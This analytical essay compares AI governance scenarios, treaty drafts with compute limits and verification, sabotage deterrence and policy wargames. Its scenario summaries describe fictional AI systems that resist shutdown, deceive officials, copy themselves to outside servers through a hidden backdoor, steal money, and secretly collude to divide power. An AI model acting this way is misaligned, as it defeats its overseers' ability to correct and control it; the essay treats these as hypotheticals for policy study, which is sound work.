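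The background evidence also describes influence in both directions. Cooperation makes global safety standards possible, while poor security can frighten governments into cooperating. This is sensible, but it means a department cannot infer a causal effect from the chart.

### *Take-Off* in 2029

In *Take-Off*, the lack of cooperation causes real harm. From 2029, the leading AI systems outperform human experts at almost all cognitive tasks. The US government and the leading American companies control these systems through a partnership. It gives the other Five Eyes countries limited access several months later, and the public gets access several months after that. China has nationalised its AI sector and is close behind.

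During training, the leading AI system acquired goals that its developers neither intended nor noticed, including resistance to human control. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server. Officials and companies dismiss the warnings and let the AI run critical systems because they fear losing the race, the AI is good at deceiving them, and each fix appears to work. Meanwhile, states take greater risks because even a small lead in AI might let an adversary disable their defences.

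The race helps cause the disaster here because it leads people to ignore the evidence. But no government in the narrative proposes an agreement, so readers can't learn whether other governments would have accepted one or kept to it. All five British narratives have this limitation. They describe conditions in 2030 in detail but include little about the decisions that produced them.

The Government Office for Science left British policy out of its scenarios so that departments could test their own policies against each future. But in *Augmented Growth* the UK, as a member of the Five Eyes, has already agreed to the standards, so a diplomat can't use that scenario to find out whether Britain should help to write them. For such questions the office suggests backcasting, in which a department chooses a future it wants and works backwards to the steps required. It also recommends testing plans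 against surprises, such as universal support for safety standards.

Users can also change the meaning of the cooperation axis. When the UK's health department adapted the scenarios, it took "global cooperation" to mean whether the country builds or buys its AI and how much influence it has over international standards. These are reasonable concerns for a health department, but they are very different from whether rival powers restrain each other.

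### A treaty as a yes-or-no variable

One of the nine factors in the other set is a "Multilateral AI Safety Agreement". The Centre for Future Generations counts this as happening if at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, adopt a binding framework that restricts the development of AI models above some threshold, either everywhere or outside designated international companies. This definition is much more precise than a score of 5, and an observer could check whether it has been met.

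The definition doesn't require anyone to monitor or enforce the agreement. The team included the factor because it believed a treaty would align incentives, prevent reckless acceleration and make development safer. That may well be true, but it is an assumption of the stories rather than a finding.

A yes-or-no variable also cannot represent a deal between the US and China alone, which the experts surveyed by CFR considered the most likely route to binding rules. The written stories are better here, because they include several arrangements that fall short of the definition.

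| Scenario | Ending | What happens to international institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | A Bright Winter | States agree on voluntary biosecurity rules, but AI is too weak to design new pathogens anyway |
| Plateau | Decentralised Mayhem | After a wave of cybercrime, NATO and the EU expand their cyber agencies |
| Big AI | The Agent Economy | They play no significant part |
| Big AI | Silicon Blackmail | The EU weakens its data rules when AI companies threaten to leave |
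| Diplomacy | Licensed Utopia | A treaty creates licences for advanced AI, which the IAEA enforces |
| Diplomacy | Unstable Pause | A US–China limit on releasing models gives way to competition |
| Arms Race | Hot War | The US rejects a pause, and war follows |
| Arms Race | Multipolar World | Auditors monitor a truce that followed a nuclear standoff |
| Take-off | The Cognitive Revolution | AI systems coordinate countries into something like a world government |
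| Take-off | Loss of Control | Misaligned AI systems take power from every government |

Only *Licensed Utopia* clearly meets the definition of a multilateral agreement. In most of the other endings where institutions grow stronger, they do so after the harm has occurred or because of something the technology has made possible. *Silicon Blackmail* is unusual because the institution loses to companies. The EU retreats because European businesses depend so heavily on three American firms. Even full agreement between governments might not have prevented this.

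In the shared storyline of the *Take-off* scenario, an institution with many members fails because its coverage is incomplete. Europe leads an effort to establish global biosecurity rules, but terrorists find a laboratory outside the main oversight frameworks that makes DNA without screening its customers. They release a virus, but intelligence agencies and a lockdown prevent a pandemic.

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, the web edition of the set, arranges the scenarios by the speed of AI progress and how concentrated its development is, with no axis for cooperation. Its five takeaways for policymakers emphasise resilience, such as better cybersecurity and stronger domestic institutions, and don't call for a treaty. A European government could pursue these measures without first persuading the US and China.

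### *Diplomacy* from the accident to the agreement

The decisive year in *Diplomacy* begins with an accident in late 2027. An AI agent called Nova, used by millions of people, receives a request to make fast profits from cryptocurrency. It finds a hidden way, created by an earlier copy of itself, into its developer's computers and uses it to copy itself to rented servers abroad. The copies steal about $140,000 before the developer and the US military's cyber command shut them down.

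The sum is tiny, but the public reaction is enormous. The US president asks American companies to pause new deployments, and governments meet in Washington in early 2028. They agree to fund safety research jointly and set up a Global AI Security Institute in London. They also discuss a monitoring agency, but they disagree on whether to create a new body or expand the IAEA, and the plans remain vague. By mid-2028, companies in both countries have resumed work on more capable systems.

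In February 2029, the most cautious American company announces that it can no longer make its newest model safe to release. It asks the US and China to ban models above a certain capability, including models used only inside companies. The two presidents negotiate over a hotline set up after the accident. Neither will stop domestic research, since each fears a secret project on the other side. They agree to restrict public releases instead, and to ban open-source models trained with more than 10²⁷ operations.

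In Özcan and colleagues' scenario, the presidents agree to regulate public releases but not internal training runs, which are more dangerous but harder to see. This is roughly what one would expect given Ho and colleagues' doubts about monitoring across geopolitical divides.

The scenario then splits into two endings, which share the accident, the summit and the agreement. In *Licensed Utopia*, a company finds a way to detect deception inside AI systems in October 2029, and six months later researchers can reliably prevent it. The US, the EU, China and dozens of other countries sign their treaty only after this, following a year of debate. In *Unstable Pause*, companies adopt a design that no longer reasons in readable text, and safety research falls behind.

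Both endings start with the same institutions, so the institutions can't explain why one goes well. The difference is mostly luck in research. Cooperation contributes, because the research programmes agreed at the summit help to produce the early advances in *Licensed Utopia*, but the same programmes do much less in *Unstable Pause*. The treaty is largely a result of success, since states find it easier to license advanced AI once somebody knows how to make it safe.

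The agreement even does some harm in *Unstable Pause*, because companies can't release their newest models and foreign safety institutes and universities have to test their ideas on older ones. The pause also collapses without any cheating that better inspections could have caught. In 2031, a new US president approves a 12-month "controlled pilot" of the restricted systems, and China announces its own within days.

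### *Arms Race* and the missing verification

*Arms Race* treats institutions as background to a contest between two states. One of its opening assumptions is that no one can reliably verify who is training advanced AI or where. In July 2028, the Chinese president proposes a pause on military AI and links it to Chinese action over Taiwan. The US refuses because it could not verify the pause. A month later, China invades Taiwan in one ending and blockades it in the other.

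Agreement comes before verification in *Multipolar World*, although the opposite order may at first seem necessary. The blockade leads to a nuclear standoff, and the two countries then agree to pause some military AI programmes even though neither can check on the other. They agree because refusing has become more dangerous, not because verification technology has improved. Auditors arrive at data centres and chip factories afterwards, and gain powers each time one side accuses the other of cheating.

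The Centre for Future Generations first assumed that a state-backed race would end in acute conflict. It added the more peaceful ending late, after experts argued that a long and tense rivalry was also possible. This was a sensible correction, and it shows how much what happens to an institution in a scenario depends on who comments on the draft.

### Climate scenarios and the case for numbers

One of the think tank's templates was the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, a set of scenarios used in climate research. They combine stories about how societies develop with modelled figures for factors such as population and income. Researchers can treat government the same way, by scoring each country on factors such as corruption and the rule of law and projecting the scores under each story.

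Such an index replaces a vague phrase like "weak governance" with a score for each country, which can go into a model of, say, how well people would cope with floods. It also makes implausible scenarios easier to spot. If a country's institutions have improved slowly for decades, a scenario in which they become excellent in three years needs an explanation.

However, an index of this kind measures domestic government, and two countries with honest courts and competent officials may still refuse to let each other's inspectors into their data centres. The index would help with the narrower problem of whether a state that signs a treaty could make its own companies obey it. It would also be less useful over the short periods that most AI scenarios cover. Climate pathways run to the end of the century, whereas the British scenarios stop at 2030, with a brief look towards 2040, and national institutions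 rarely change much in four years.

The argument against quantifying the effect of international institutions is that the numbers would look more exact than they are, because there is no past AI treaty to project from. The Centre for Future Generations argues that the speed of AI development and uncertainty about its governance limit the value of historical analogies. The Government Office for Science argues more broadly that calculating probabilities cannot remove this kind of uncertainty. The discrepancy between 4 and 5 in its own chart is a small example of numbers appearing more exact than they are.

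Still, the think tank did put numbers on the largest amount of computing used to train a model and on AI systems' performance on a test of AI research tasks. It calls the research scores illustrative and advises readers to compare trends across scenarios rather than rely on single figures. Because it published its assumptions, readers can criticise them and notice things that would be much harder to see in a purely verbal account. For example, *Diplomacy* and *Arms Race* both begin with computing growing by a factor of 3.25 a year. The later slowdown in *Diplomacy* comes from the accident, and the treaty has no separate effect on the projection.

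Numbers are therefore most useful when they measure something definite. A scenario could state how many countries belong to a treaty, what share of the world's AI chips the inspectors can find, and how long a country can refuse them entry before others act. A single score for the treaty's strength would hide these details. The treaty in *Licensed Utopia* has dozens of members and on-site inspections. The first serious security breach comes from a country outside the treaty, and no member is ever caught cheating, so Özcan and colleagues never have to decide what the penalty for cheating would be.

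## Scenarios that depend on a treaty to halt or slow AI

A treaty meant for real governments, unlike the one in *Licensed Utopia*, has to specify what happens to a state that cheats. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, has drafted one with penalties ranging from extra monitoring to military strikes on data centres. Its draft is one of several recent scenarios in which an agreement between states determines how the future goes. Some of these agreements stop AI development, others only slow it, and in one story an AI system enforces the agreement.

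### MIRI's four trajectories

In May 2025, MIRI's governance team published *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, which compares four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. The table below sorts the judgments in MIRI's *Summary* of the paper by type of danger. "Loss of control" means AI systems pursue goals nobody intended and people cannot stop them. "Lock-in" means harmful conditions become permanent, for example under a dictatorship.

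| Trajectory | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | States build the means to stop AI development, then probably use them | The halt prevents it | Monitoring reduces it | Cooperation reduces the risk | Cooperation reduces the risk |
| US National Project | The US races to superintelligence and tries to control AI worldwide | Extremely high risk | Not discussed | Significant risk | Significant risk |
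| Light-Touch | Governments leave most decisions to AI companies | Nothing reduces the risk | Much higher risk | Perhaps slightly lower risk than with a national project | Perhaps slightly lower risk than with a national project |
| Threat of Sabotage | States threaten or attack each other's most advanced projects | Some risk remains | Not discussed | Sabotage could start one | Not discussed |

MIRI prefers the first trajectory, which combines an off switch with a halt. The off switch is the equipment, law and organisation that would let governments shut down dangerous AI projects and confirm that nobody is running others. The halt is a long moratorium on the most advanced systems, during which narrow AI for uses such as medicine could continue.

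States could build the off switch without agreeing that they will ever need it, since even a government that doubts the danger might want the option of halting AI development. MIRI wants the work to begin now because it could take years. An accident might later persuade governments to use the switch for a short pause and then a longer one.

The case for the halt needs a stronger premise than the case for the off switch. It assumes that current methods will by default produce AI that nobody can control, probably leading to human extinction. If so, it hardly matters which country or company wins the race, because the winner loses control too. Someone who put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could accept the whole argument for the off switch and still oppose the halt.

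The comparison is also uneven because MIRI mostly judges the first trajectory on the assumption that states cooperate and monitoring works, but judges the other three partly by how they might go wrong. Kilian and colleagues' definition of "strong" governance had the same problem. A fairer comparison would include a failed halt, in which most countries stop and one continues in secret. MIRI's draft treaty is more informative about this case than its list of trajectories, because the treaty has to include a way to detect a country that cheats.

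### Which training runs the treaty would ban

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give the full text of the treaty, with a commentary on each article, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They would prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities before training it. The treaty therefore limits the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations).

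- A new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP is illegal.
- Further training of an existing model is illegal above 10²³ FLOP.
- Below those limits but above 10²² FLOP, a run needs permission and inspectors watch it.
- Anything smaller needs no permission.

The top limit, 10²⁴ FLOP, is lower than the amount of compute companies already use to train some models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, but no one could train new ones with that much compute. In Özcan and colleagues' *Diplomacy*, by contrast, the ban on open-source models starts at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times higher.

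The treaty also requires any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s (an AI chip made by Nvidia) to be in a facility that the government has declared. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would break the rule by accident. Governments have 120 days to find all such clusters, list them and move them into declared facilities, where inspectors monitor them continuously. Owners keep their chips and can use them to run existing models. If the inspectors cannot tell what some chips are doing, the operator must switch them off.

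### The thresholds applied to one training run

A company in a member state would need about three and a half days to train a new language model with 3 × 10²³ FLOP on 1,000 H100s, at the speed that Scher and colleagues assume.

The run is large enough to need permission but too small to be illegal. Before it starts, the government has to report it and hand over the training code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector must both be at the facility and approve the run in writing, and either can refuse. The code may use only techniques from an approved list.

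If the company instead spent the same 3 × 10²³ FLOP improving a model that predates the treaty, the run would be illegal because it would use three times the compute allowed for such models. This limit is stricter because many powerful models are already public. Nobody can recall them, but governments can try to stop people from making them much more capable.

The original run would also become illegal after just under 12 days, when the same 1,000 chips would pass 10²⁴ FLOP. Someone therefore has to keep monitoring the run even after it receives written approval on the first day.

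If the company cheated using 16 H100s, the largest cluster it can keep undeclared, the run would take about seven months. Scher and colleagues accept that small clusters can do some illegal training, and calculate that 16 chips would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A secret cluster of 1,000 chips is more worrying because in a year it could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than the estimated 2 × 10²⁵ used to train GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023.

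### How small a cluster can inspectors find?

A data centre with more than 100,000 H100s is hard to hide because it is large and uses a lot of electricity. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably also find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite hard to find. The treaty requires governments to declare clusters much smaller than those a rival could reliably detect.

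Governments would narrow the gap by combining sales records, police powers, satellite images and reports from whistleblowers. Other treaty members would offer the whistleblowers asylum. New chips are easier to track than old ones because few companies can make them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors for AI chips, and ASML, in the Netherlands, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits.

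With today's methods, 1,000 hidden chips could probably train a model roughly as capable as the leading ones of a few years ago, far short of superintelligence. But methods are improving, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the FLOP needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after about two and a half years a single H100 could achieve what takes 16 today, and inspectors would have to look for individual chips.

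This is why the treaty also bans research into more efficient training methods, better AI chips, and techniques for training one model across many small sites. This ban is perhaps the hardest of the treaty's rules to verify. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work, and be stationed in organisations that do similar work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make such monitoring conceivable. They also admit that a handful of people with ordinary computers could pursue a new approach to AI without attracting attention. If that research succeeded, the limits on chips would delay AI progress less and less.

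### Two countries with a veto

An Executive Council runs the treaty, and its first members are the United States and China. A technical body manages the inspectors and can propose new thresholds, but either country can veto its decisions.

The Council must also agree unanimously before inspectors can visit a suspicious site that a government has not declared. The government then has 24 hours to let them in. If American intelligence found what looked like a secret data centre in western China, the US could ask for an inspection, but China could block it. China could also block a finding that it had broken the treaty, because that requires unanimity too. Brazil and France, which have no seat on the Council, could not block an inspection or a finding against them.

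Scher and colleagues expect the US and China to rely on their own intelligence agencies as well as on shared inspections, and the treaty gives both countries everything the technical body learns. This is realistic, but it means that while the treaty subjects most members to inspections and penalties, between the US and China it is closer to an agreement about what each will spy on and when each may attack.

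An accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, take away chips, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions, which include cyberattacks on AI projects, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. Protective Actions are a last resort, but a member with credible evidence may take them without waiting for the Council, which reviews them afterwards. The attacker must explain publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop, and it may not annex territory or use the threat as a pretext for a wider war.

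The commentary defends stating all this openly because a consequence is more likely to deter states if they can foresee it. Members also promise not to retaliate against a justified strike. Neither the US nor China seems likely to keep that promise after missiles have hit its data centres, and each would know this about the other when deciding whether to strike.

### States outside the treaty

Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment to make them, to a state that had refused to join, and could attack its data centres if it tried to build superintelligence. The state could still rent computing power from members, under the inspectors' supervision. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes further and reserves potentially dangerous AI chips and chip factories for members.

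Leaving is even harder, because a departing state has to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable all its large clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they found no clear precedent for such strict terms. The terms are strict because a state could otherwise join, build up an AI industry with the members' help, and then leave.

The states most tempted to build superintelligence couldn't avoid these rules by staying out of the treaty, so the treaty's effect would be easier to distinguish from a selection effect. It would also be much harder to call the treaty voluntary.

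### Political will and technical change

Scher and colleagues write that neither the US nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. In the conference version, published in July 2026, they still report that the political will does not exist. They also cite a nonbinding statement from late 2025 in which tens of thousands of people called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it.

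They therefore suggest a gradual route. The US and China would begin with a joint declaration and shared research on verification, then exchange confidential information about their most powerful systems, test limits on training, and only later adopt the full treaty. Each step is easier than signing the final text at once, but the route takes time, and delay is risky given their technical caveats.

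Scher and colleagues believe that their treaty would be sufficient if states adopted it today, but that new methods could weaken it. Training is fairly easy to recognise because it needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. Inspectors can exploit this by allowing only slow connections. But if finished models could do AI research themselves, inspectors would also have to check what those models were working on, which is far harder. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously have this ability. If models gained it before a treaty came into force, the treaty would need more intrusive inspections than the ones they describe.

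Chips might eventually have mechanisms that report their use to inspectors, so they would not need to be gathered in declared facilities. Scher and colleagues expect it to take two to five years to develop mechanisms secure enough to resist a competent government, plus time to install them.

The political and technical problems make each other worse. Governments seem most likely to accept a halt after AI has frightened them, but systems capable of frightening them may also make a halt hard to verify.

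### A slowdown until 2040

The AI Futures Project, whose members include former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a different kind of treaty scenario, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. In this scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it by ten years. The group calls this path Plan A and presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the group's call for a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries would develop AI slowly and safely. *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post by a contributor to the project, says the plan depends on a joint system of AI regulation.

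Development continues throughout, except for a pause in the mid-2030s at systems that outperform top human experts. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of a podcast interview Kokotajlo gave that month, he and his coauthors give Plan A or something like it a 5–20% chance of happening, and he puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does. He considers every alternative worse. A government deciding whether to sign would want to know how much worse, because the benefit of the treaty is the difference between that 15% and the risk without it.

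The same summary reports that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare. Equipping them for verification would initially cost less than $10 billion. A secret project using smuggled chips supposedly couldn't keep up with legal projects.

MIRI would find the 99% less reassuring. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of hidden chips, however small their share of the total. Both positions make sense because they concern different treaties. A secret project has to overtake legal projects that are still advancing under a slowdown, whereas under a halt the legal projects have stopped, so even a small secret project gets closer to them every month. A halt therefore needs better monitoring than a slowdown, even though it is a simpler rule.

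The AI Futures Project estimates that a covert project would have less than a 10% chance of both staying hidden and progressing fast enough to win, and concludes that it would not be worth trying. But a 10% chance of dominating the world might tempt a government that expected only mild sanctions if it failed. One reader objected that China would gain from joining the treaty and cheating even if its secret project failed, because the treaty would slow America down. China would get the same benefit by joining honestly, so this isn't a reason to cheat, but it is a reason for an American president to suspect China's motives for signing.

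Supporters of a slowdown also disagree about what to slow. In the online discussion of the plan, a contributor to the project preferred to restrict the supply of chips and let research continue, which he thought could gain 15 to 30 years in many circumstances. Another reader wanted to stop researchers from sharing new methods, because an efficient enough method might not need a data centre. A co-author of the plan replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe. A third participant asked what would happen if the American and Chinese governments both learned such a method and kept it from everyone else. Each could then run superintelligent systems without the other's knowledge. Secrecy would thus keep the method from small groups but not from the two governments most tempted to cheat.

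Other critics reject the whole approach. Semafor reports that people who favour faster AI development dismissed the fear of extinction behind Plan A. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, start from the premise that AI can amplify a state's power, which is why the US, China and others invest so heavily in it. Supporters of a treaty can accept that premise, since an unrestrained race becomes more dangerous as AI offers more power. But a state would then also gain more by cheating.

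### Consensus-1, an AI system that enforces a treaty

In the scenarios so far, people detect violations and decide how to respond. The AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, gives this work to an AI system called Consensus-1. In the darker of its two endings, American and Chinese AI systems design Consensus-1 together, the two governments accept it as part of a peace deal, and Consensus-1 later wipes out humanity.

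In a later story, written with help from the project, Consensus-1 is more successful. In 2027, three American companies race each other and a Chinese rival. One American system, Agent-4, is secretly hostile to its makers. When the US government orders it shut down, Agent-4 spreads copies of itself abroad and persuades more than a dozen governments to use them. Deep-2, the leading Chinese system, is secretly allied with Agent-4. A third system, Elara-3, is loyal to the United States.

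In December, Iran attacks an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates with drones, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if the US continues to develop AI. The three AI systems then negotiate, and agree to support a public arms control treaty and to divide the rest of the universe. Deep-2 gets half, Agent-4 a quarter, and Elara-3 a quarter on behalf of the US and its allies. Senior American officials know about this second deal, but China's leaders don't.

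At first, states enforce the treaty by crude physical means, shutting down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cutting the fast cables between the remaining chips so that nobody can train new models. Intelligence agencies search for hidden chips, which they hope make up less than 5% of the total. Factories then produce chips that can run only Consensus-1. By the end of 2028, it runs on most of the world's AI chips, and a speed limit on AI development replaces the ban.

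Consensus-1 removes one of the main weaknesses of human institutions, since enforcement no longer depends on a government being willing to punish a powerful violator. But the power to enforce the treaty now belongs to whoever designed the enforcer, and the designers here include Agent-4 and Deep-2, two of the systems the treaty ought to restrain. Consensus-1 works as they intended and carries out the secret bargain as well as the public one. China's government later falls despite the treaty's near-perfect enforcement, and learns too late that Deep-2 had betrayed it.

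The story also assumes that somebody can build an AI system that reliably does what its designers agreed. Even the superhuman designers aren't entirely certain they have succeeded. Human governments would need to check Consensus-1 for hidden goals before trusting it, and one of the main reasons for wanting a treaty is that they have no dependable way to do this. If they could check Consensus-1, they could also check their own AI systems and would have less need for a halt. They might still need Consensus-1 to stop them from using obedient AI against each other.

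A treaty can be enforced automatically without an intelligent enforcer. Scher and colleagues mention chips with locks that stop them from working unless several governments keep renewing their licences. Engineers from each country could examine such a lock more easily than they could examine the goals of a superhuman AI. But any of those governments could shut down the others' AI industries, even if nobody had broken the treaty.

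### Deterrence by sabotage

States might restrain each other without a treaty. MIRI compares its Threat of Sabotage trajectory to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), an idea from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Hendrycks and colleagues. If one country came close to building an AI system that could give it a decisive advantage, its rivals would threaten to sabotage the project. They could break into its computers, corrupt the model during training or, in extreme cases, destroy data centres and chip factories. Each country would expect this and hold back.

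Such a system is attractive because it requires no signed agreement and no trust in inspectors. With it, the US in *Arms Race* could have refused the unverifiable pause and still threatened any Chinese project that went too far.

MIRI doubts that rivals would notice such a project in time. Scher and colleagues accept that the largest data centres are easy to see, which supports the case for sabotage. But rivals can't tell from a building how capable the model inside has become. A state may act too late if it waits for clear evidence, or attack a harmless project if it acts on weak evidence. MIRI suggests that agreements on monitoring could help. They probably could, but a system based on sabotage would then need at least some of the institutions it was meant to replace.

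Sabotage could also lead to war. Supporters might reasonably answer that a state can begin with a limited cyberattack, and that an unrestrained race to superintelligence could cause a war anyway. But the victim decides whether an attack was limited, and it may not know at first who attacked or whether worse is coming. In the Consensus-1 story, the US retaliates against Iran's drone attack but stops short of a wider war, partly because Elara-3 advises restraint. The story could as easily have had the president ignore that advice.

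MIRI's remaining objection is that countries might give up the race for military advantage but continue to build powerful AI for profit, which would carry the same danger of losing control. Countries could respond by threatening every dangerous project, whatever its purpose, but rivals would then have to agree on what counts as dangerous. Otherwise, a company could provoke an attack without knowing that it had exceeded a limit. The FLOP limits in MIRI's treaty would provide a rough threshold.

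The two approaches are similar in that MIRI's treaty also allows sabotage if everything else fails. The treaty adds a published limit, regular inspections and, except in an emergency, five days for the accused government to explain itself before anyone attacks. Those days could prevent a war over a misunderstanding, but a government that really was close to superintelligence could use the time to finish building it.

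## Simulation games with human players

In a simulation game, unlike a written scenario, different people play each side, and nobody knows in advance whether a state accused of breaking a treaty will confess or stall. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming research at the Hoover Institution, lists four elements of a wargame: human players, rules, consequences and an immersive scenario. The rules and consequences matter most for modelling international institutions because they determine what happens to a player who breaks a treaty.

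### How Intelligence Rising works

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes an early version, which had been played at more than 30 events, the largest with 70 participants. At first, players chose their own roles and could attempt anything, and some represented the United Nations or the European Union.

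A later, more structured version has eight roles. Two players are the US president and secretary of defense, and two are their Chinese counterparts. The other four are the chief executives and heads of AI research at Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Tencent. Nobody plays an international organisation, so if the players set up an inspectorate, it has no staff who might leak a report or resist pressure from a member state.

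In each turn, players negotiate and then choose public and secret actions. They may sign agreements, share data or hardware, poach researchers, spy on each other and sabotage each other's systems. Each organisation has a limited supply of research "talent", and a player rolls one die for each unit assigned to a project. A chart shows which technologies must be developed before others. The game also tracks "world chaos", a general measure of instability.

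In the open-ended version, a turn covers one or two years and a game usually lasts four to eight turns. After each turn, the facilitator describes how the world has changed. At the end of the game, the facilitator reveals all the secrets in a discussion.

### Who decides whether a treaty holds

In the open-ended games, the result of an action depended heavily on the facilitator's beliefs about how governments, companies and technology behave, which Avin and colleagues call the facilitator's "world model". Some facilitators also used a random number generator, but they still had to choose the odds.

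The later game, described in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2024), handles cheating on treaties with an optional, secret "defection check" as one step of a turn. This improves on Kilian and colleagues' survey, which could not represent a state that signs a treaty and then cheats. But because the check is optional, treaties might look more fragile in one game than in another simply because its facilitator used the check.

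The facilitator's beliefs about detection can matter even more. Suppose the American and Chinese players ban some line of research, and the Chinese team secretly continues it for four turns. If the facilitator gives American intelligence a 20% chance of finding the project each turn, the project has a 41% chance of staying secret throughout. If the chance of detection is 60% each turn, that falls to less than 3%. Two groups could therefore make identical choices up to the moment of discovery and still reach opposite conclusions about whether treaties work.

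### Races and agreements in 43 games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Their evidence comes from the facilitators' memories and records, and they had forms for only 17 of the games. Relying on memory is a particular problem because a dramatic betrayal is easier to recall than a treaty that everyone quietly obeyed.

In simulation games with human players, AI races tend to destabilise the simulated world, and avoiding catastrophe tends to depend on international cooperation. Players often reach agreements, but these are not always robust. Cybersecurity also matters a great deal, as do unexpected crises that change the direction of a game.

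TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris that went especially badly. The 12 players were former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. No team spent anything on safety research that turn, even though human-level AI was within reach. The moderator warned that an AI catastrophe was now a matter of time, but the teams kept racing. In the game's 2027, one team released a powerful model without knowing whether it was safe, and the model improved itself, escaped and killed everyone.

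The moderator supplied the link between neglecting safety and catastrophe, so this game isn't independent evidence that a race would end in extinction. TIME points out that the rules reflect the game makers' view that powerful AI will arrive within a few years and will probably be dangerous. The players' behaviour is better evidence, because the rules let them pay for safety research or negotiate, and they did neither after an explicit warning.

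Avin and colleagues noticed that in almost all their games, players put all the resources they could into more advanced technology, even when its value was unclear and earlier advances had caused harm. Governments might do the same, but the game itself may partly explain this behaviour. People playing strategy games often want to unlock the next technology just to see what it does, whereas a real finance ministry would presumably ask what the spending was for.

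In the early games, players reached agreements more readily if they were inclined to help each other, if cooperation started early and continued, or if everyone recognised a common threat, such as an unsafe system near completion or a major accident. Players sometimes forgave spying and sabotage once such a threat appeared. This supports the order of events in *Diplomacy*, Özcan and colleagues' scenario, in which an accident leads governments to negotiate.

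### What the makers say the game does badly

Avin and colleagues acknowledge several faults in the game. Players often know roughly what a US president wants but much less about what the head of an AI laboratory wants. As the number of available technologies grows, some players choose among them at random. The game focuses on powerful people and neglects those with little influence, and it compresses dramatic technological change into a few years.

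The short timeline probably makes institutions look weaker than they are, because a treaty organisation can take years to hire inspectors and earn its members' trust. But a player acting as president can sign a treaty without persuading a legislature or facing voters, which makes agreements look easier to reach than they are. It is hard to say which error is larger.

Technology Strategy Roleplay, the British charity that now manages Intelligence Rising, also aims to raise awareness of the risks of AI. Gruetzemacher, who moderated the Paris game, told TIME that he hoped players would leave with "a more visceral sense of how fast things can go catastrophically wrong". That aim is reasonable for a training exercise, but in a study of how races end, it means that the people reporting the results helped produce them and wanted players to learn a particular lesson. Money seems a smaller concern,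 since roughly half the games were unpaid and facilitators received a fixed rate for work with paying clients.

### American officials and a rogue AI

RAND runs shorter exercises in which all participants are on the same side. In its *Robot Insurgency* scenario, they play senior members of the US National Security Council, which advises the president on security. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs that began in spring 2025.

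Of the 50 participants, seven were current or former US government principals, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One of the four groups had 11 analysts and only one person with government experience.

In the first of two turns, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. The players have to decide how to treat China before they learn, a week later, that AI agents outside anyone's control caused the attack and are spreading around the world.

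| Suspected attacker | Response that players favoured | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Opponent |
| Terrorists | Form a broad international coalition | Desired member |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks before it spreads | Essential partner |

The players recognised that they could hardly mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same time. A government that guesses wrong about the source of an attack in the first week may therefore ruin the cooperation it needs a week later. This suggests that a shared procedure for investigating attacks might be a valuable part of an AI treaty even if it never caught a state cheating.

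All four groups considered international cooperation, including with China, vital once they knew the attacker was a rogue AI. They wanted a back channel to Beijing already in place and diplomatic plans they could use at once. Smith and colleagues list seven capabilities and five plans that participants asked for. None of these is an international organisation, and the closest requests were for ways to talk to other governments quickly.

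One group also pointed out that the rogue AI would probably have compromised ordinary telecommunications. A hotline like the one in *Diplomacy* would therefore need to work while an accident was still spreading through the network.

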